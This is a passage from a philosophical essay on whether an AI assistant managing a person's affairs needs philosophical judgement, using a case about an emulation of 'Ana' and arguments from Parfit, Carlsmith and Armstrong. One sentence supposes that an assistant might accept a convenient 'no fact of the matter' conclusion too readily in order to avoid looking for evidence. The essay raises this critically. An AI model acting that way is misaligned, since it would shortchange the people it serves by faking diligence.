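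The objection therefore succeeds if premise 5 means that the assistant needs a theory of death or personal identity, but not if "philosophical" has Carlsmith's broader sense, which includes working out how a concept should apply to a new case. The assistant would have to do the same work even if we called it good judgement instead.

### Questions with no answer

Another objection is that the assistant needn't worry about getting the answer right if there is no right answer. Parfit imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If no rule or law covers the case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club. Parfit calls such a question "empty", because someone could know everything that had happened without answering it. People can still choose an answer, but they are only choosing between two descriptions of the same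 events.

Parfit thinks that questions about whether a person has survived can be empty. Carlsmith similarly doubts that there is always a true answer about whether a concept still applies after an ontological shift. He thinks the answer may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using the concept.

Even if "Is the emulation Ana?" is an empty question, the assistant may not be free to choose either answer, so premise 4 could still be true. Suppose Parfit's old club had left 10,000 dollars in a bank and the new club asked for it. Paying and refusing are different events, not two descriptions of the same one, so the bank would need a reason for its choice, such as what the old members had been saving for. Similarly, there may be an answer to whether Ana would have wanted the emulation to have 6,000 dollars a month, even if there is no answer to whether it is Ana.

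The objection is stronger if that second question has no answer either. Perhaps nothing Ana ever wanted has any bearing on emulations. Premise 4 would then fail, because there would be nothing in her concept for the assistant to judge. The assistant could follow a default without wronging her, although it would still have to be fair to her children and to the emulation. But it would need good grounds for believing that there was no fact about what she wanted, which is itself a philosophical conclusion. An assistant might accept that conclusion too readily to avoid looking for evidence.

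### The ethics of a role

Stuart Armstrong argues that developers can build a trustworthy assistant without settling fundamental ethics. In his view, an agent acting for someone mostly needs the ethics of its role. It shouldn't defraud or deceive anyone, and it should obey the law, serve its principal and ask when it is unsure. People largely agree about how to deal decently with others, even though moral theories differ.

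This is also an objection to premise 5, and it holds for most of the assistant's work. The ethics of the assistant's role will probably be enough to guide every ordinary payment it makes for Ana. Those ethics will also help with the estate, because they forbid misleading the older children about the baby. But they don't determine whether the baby is one of Ana's children. After a scan, even "serve your principal" is unclear, since Ana and her emulation disagree about who the principal is.

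Armstrong doesn't offer the ethics of a role as a complete answer, since he also wants to teach AI systems to extend people's values. If he is right, an assistant will have to make philosophical judgements less often, but it may still have to make some. Similarly, nobody expects a human executor to have a theory of the family, but an executor who left out the baby might have to explain that decision to a court.
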